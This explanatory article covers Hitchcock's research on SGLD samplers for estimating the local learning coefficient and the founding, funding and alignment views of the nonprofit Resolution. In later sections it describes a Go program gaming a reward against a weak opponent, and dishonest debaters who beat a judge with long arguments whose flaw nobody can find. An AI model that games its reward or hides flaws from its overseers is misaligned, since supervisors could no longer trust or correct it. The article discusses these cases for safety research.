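Their experiments also fall outside the conditions of Watanabe's theorems, which assume a prior confined to a bounded region of parameter space. The pull towards w₀ corresponds to a bell-shaped prior, which becomes very small far from w₀ but never reaches zero. In practice the sampler stays in a limited region around its starting point, but no one yet knows what determines its size. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider this a central question. They write that a proof for bounded spaces might be possible but would not explain their results, because nothing in their experiments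 imposes a boundary.

Exact calculation avoids the problem for very small models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) cites Hitchcock and Hoogland on the lack of convergence guarantees and gives an algorithm that finds the exact LLC for any polynomial in two variables in a bounded number of steps. Neural networks have far too many parameters for this method.

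### Later use of the samplers

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which Hoogland co-wrote, reports a similar comparison. The researchers tried many settings on a deep linear network with a known LLC and found that RMSPropSGLD worked better than plain SGLD. Within a certain range, RMSPropSGLD's results hardly depended on the constant a or on how quickly the running average discounts old gradients. The researchers then used the benchmark to narrow down the settings for measuring how individual training examples influence a network.

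Others have applied the method to much larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses Hitchcock and Hoogland's version of RMSPropSGLD on reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems. One of them is based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters, roughly 90 times as many as the largest networks in the benchmark. Plain SGLD is also still used. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) sets its step size to 0.003 in one experiment and 0.0005 in another, because the sampler needed tuning to stay numerically stable.

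Hitchcock used RMSPropSGLD again, with Delaney and other colleagues, in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) to measure how a network's loss responds to small changes in the distribution of its data. One network, with 15 million parameters, learned to generate 16 by 16 grids in which filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. Its training data mixed grids with different probabilities of a square being filled.

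The sampled parameters suggested that the network would learn about the paths more easily from grids with a low probability. Hitchcock and colleagues then trained new networks on data weighted towards low or high probabilities, and the networks given more low-probability grids learned faster. Neither the raw loss nor the size of the gradient pointed to this choice of data, though a measure comparing the directions of two gradients partly did. Retraining could have proved the prediction wrong, so its success is good evidence that local sampling detects something real about a network, but it does not test whether LLC values are accurate.

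Tuning still relied largely on judgement. The researchers tried many combinations of settings and inspected plots of the loss during sampling. They rejected a combination if the loss spiked or failed to level off, or if separate runs levelled off at different values, and continued until one worked at every stage of training they had selected. They did not systematically study how much their results depend on these settings.

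## Where does Hitchcock work now, and what views on AI are on record?

Hitchcock appears to work at Resolution. In the revised version of *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) both list Resolution as an affiliation and use its email addresses. Hitchcock also lists the University of Melbourne and CSIRO, probably because the research took place there. According to a note at the end, Hitchcock completed the work as a doctoral candidate with scholarships from the Australian government and CSIRO. This suggests that the doctorate is over, but the University of Melbourne page lists Hitchcock as a graduate researcher. Hitchcock's job title and start date at Resolution do not appear to be public. The organisation took its present name in mid-2026, so the revision dates from then or later.

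### From Timaeus to Resolution

Hitchcock knew some of Resolution's founders by October 2023, when van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) introduced their new nonprofit in *Announcing Timaeus*. They named Hitchcock, then a doctoral student at Melbourne, among thirteen "friends and collaborators", so Hitchcock was an outside collaborator and not on the staff. It is unclear whether Hitchcock later took a job at Timaeus.

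Carroll and Farrugia-Roberts are on the same list, which makes it more likely that Hitchcock came to singular learning theory through the Melbourne students around Murfet. The list also includes the mathematician Simon Pepin Lehalleur, whose feedback later led Hitchcock and Hoogland to test special and generic points separately.

Timaeus started with a $142,000 grant and no central office. Hoogland, who had trained in theoretical physics, was executive director. Murfet was research director while still at the university, and left academia in early 2025 for that role, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

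In June 2026, people from Timaeus joined members of the Alignment Team at the UK government's AI Security Institute to launch a larger nonprofit called Sequent. Its seven founders include Murfet, Hoogland and Geoffrey Irving, but not Hitchcock. Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist, is also chief scientist of the new organisation, and its research directors report to Irving. In the launch announcement, Resolution counts Murfet with Irving as its initial senior scientific leadership, but gives no new job titles for Murfet or Hoogland. The main office is in Berkeley, California, and some researchers work remotely from Melbourne and London.

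Two weeks after the launch, the founders changed the name because Sequent was already the name of a startup working on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software. Resolution explained that its new name refers both to a method for generating proofs in logic and to resolution of singularities, a technique in geometry that rewrites a singular shape in coordinates that make it easier to analyse.

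Resolution of singularities is closely tied to Hitchcock's research because it is the only known general method for calculating an LLC exactly. For example, substituting a = u²v and b = u turns the loss a² + b⁴ into u⁴(1 + v²). The factor in brackets is never zero, so all the degeneracy is in u⁴. The substitution also multiplies small areas by u². In this example, the LLC is the exponent in the area factor plus one, divided by the exponent in the loss, or (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. For most neural networks, the calculation is intractable.

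Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, then awarded the organisation $160 million, more than 1,000 times Timaeus's starting grant. Resolution reported that $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving is the sole initial funder. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. It plans to spend heavily on computing for AI research assistants and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not on large training runs.

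### Why Resolution doubts that alignment is on track

The launch announcement has a section headed "Alignment is not on track", but the text is more cautious. The founders write that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive in the next few years, and that it is "unclear" whether alignment will be ready by then. They think the large AI companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to give anyone confidence, before a superintelligent system exists, that it will behave well.

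The founders' main concern is generalisation. Developers can observe a model during training and in tests they design, but they need to know how it will behave on long, large-scale tasks that they cannot easily control. The founders think most methods at the companies are reactive. Engineers find bad behaviour and train it away, which may work for a time but leaves them unable to predict when it will stop working.

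Irving gave a fuller version of the argument to Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, on June 29, 2026. Most of the evidence that current models behave reasonably well comes from tasks whose results people can still judge. Once models can do things that people cannot judge, developers will have to rely on the models to help with their own supervision, and Irving thinks the models' behaviour could change suddenly at that point.

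Irving gives the example of a program that learns the board game Go by training only against a weak opponent of fixed strength. It learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Its reward measures success against the weak player, which at first goes along with playing well but no longer does after enough training. A human judge who can no longer follow a model's work might be in the weak player's position.

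Irving also described Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. The researchers had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Reed objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that a more capable one would surely avoid racism in poems too. Irving accepted that generalisation may improve with capability but thought developers should not count on it as much as they do. The two examples show that such failures are possible, but not how likely they are in a superintelligent system, and Irving said that the companies' mixture of methods could work.

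### Theory, experiments and automated research

The founders know of no single approach that is likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue several at once. They hope to justify trust in a system in two ways. One is a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, which includes singular learning theory and developmental interpretability. The other is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

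The Timaeus researchers and the Alignment Team joined forces because each group had part of what the other needed. The founders compare training to a machine with knobs. Singular learning theory might show which knobs matter, such as the periods of training when an intervention has the most effect, but not what behaviour to aim for. The former government researchers work on scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Scalable oversight might show what behaviour to aim for, but its success depends on what the models learn.

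The third part of the plan is to have AI systems do much of the research. The founders pointed to the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and to AI's disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experimental work, because checking a proof gives a clear signal of success.

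The founders also expect theory to help them discard bad ideas. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and a test passes 90 per cent of good proposals and 10 per cent of bad ones. About 9 good proposals and 99 bad ones get through. A second test with the same error rates leaves about 8 good ones and 10 bad ones. This works only if the tests fail for different reasons. If a theoretical model and an experiment share a mistaken assumption, passing both means little more than passing one.

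Resolution's founders wrote that they were not confident that automation would work in time, even if the AI systems were not deliberately deceptive. Researchers need judgement to decide which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and in June 2026 the founders thought that AI systems had less of it than the best people. Errors of judgement are also hard to catch. The founders' response is to keep experienced researchers closely involved and to check theory and experiment against each other.

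### Can theory apply to such a vague problem?

Reed raised with Irving the objection that alignment may be too poorly specified for theory to be useful. A theorem needs exact definitions, and nobody has an exact definition of good behaviour. A proof about a simplified model might therefore not apply to the system that a company builds.

Irving replied that AI companies neglect theory mainly because they have learned from decades of experience that experiments work. That experience comes from systems below or around human level and may not apply to more capable ones. Theory lets researchers describe a superintelligent system on paper before one exists. Irving said that the companies might be right, so the field should pursue both theory and experiments.

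This explains why theory might be worth funding but does not fully answer the objection. An example Irving gave earlier in the interview answers it better. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI with human debaters, physics problems and a judge who did not know the answers. Dishonest debaters found they could win with a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could locate. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, an opponent who can only guess will nearly always pick the wrong step, and the argument will look sound.

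Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It is easy to state mathematically without defining good behaviour in general, and Irving expects it could affect any method in which models help supervise themselves. So theory can be useful for one well-defined part of alignment. But Barnes found the problem by experiment, and Irving said there is still no good solution.

Work in Hitchcock's own field gives a reason for caution about relying on proofs alone. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a 2011 theorem by Martin Hutzenthaler and colleagues as evidence against global convergence. It implies that a basic version of SGLD diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance. Deep linear networks have such gradients, yet samplers of this kind recovered useful local information about them. The theorem is correct, but an LLC estimate requires only a faithful sample of the area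 around one point. A theorem about a simplified AI system could similarly miss what matters in practice. The founders partly accept this, writing that an experiment could always add to the confidence that a proof gives.

### Hitchcock's public statements

These are the views of Resolution's founders. Hitchcock does not appear to have published any talks, interviews or forum posts about AI risk or governance, and working at Resolution is not evidence of agreement with its leaders. Van Wingerden and colleagues stated in 2023 that their listed collaborators did not necessarily share Timaeus's views.

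In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the team's five members do not want their joining to count as an endorsement of all of Resolution's other work. Gillen had worried that automating alignment research might also make AI systems more capable in general and so leave less time to prepare, but Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will avoid this by making good use of existing systems instead of improving them. Gillen also considers delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence generally more important than technical safety research. Irving told Reed that the right time to slow AI development is "now". Nothing on record shows whether Hitchcock agrees with either Gillen or Irving.

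Hitchcock's papers do support one view about method, that researchers need to check sampling-based interpretability methods against known answers. Researchers also use these samplers for measurements other than the LLC, so a fault in one sampler could distort several kinds of result. Accurate predictions would not rule out such a fault, because they show how well a model fits the data, not how faithfully the sampler represents the loss landscape.

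The problem would matter to anyone who used the LLC to monitor training for safety. If the estimate for one part of a network rises from 8 to 12, the network may have developed a new structure there, or the step size may have been too small for the earlier copy, making the first estimate too low. Hitchcock had run into this difficulty with the collision heads. Running the sampler on a network with a known LLC would show whether the sampler tends to make such errors.
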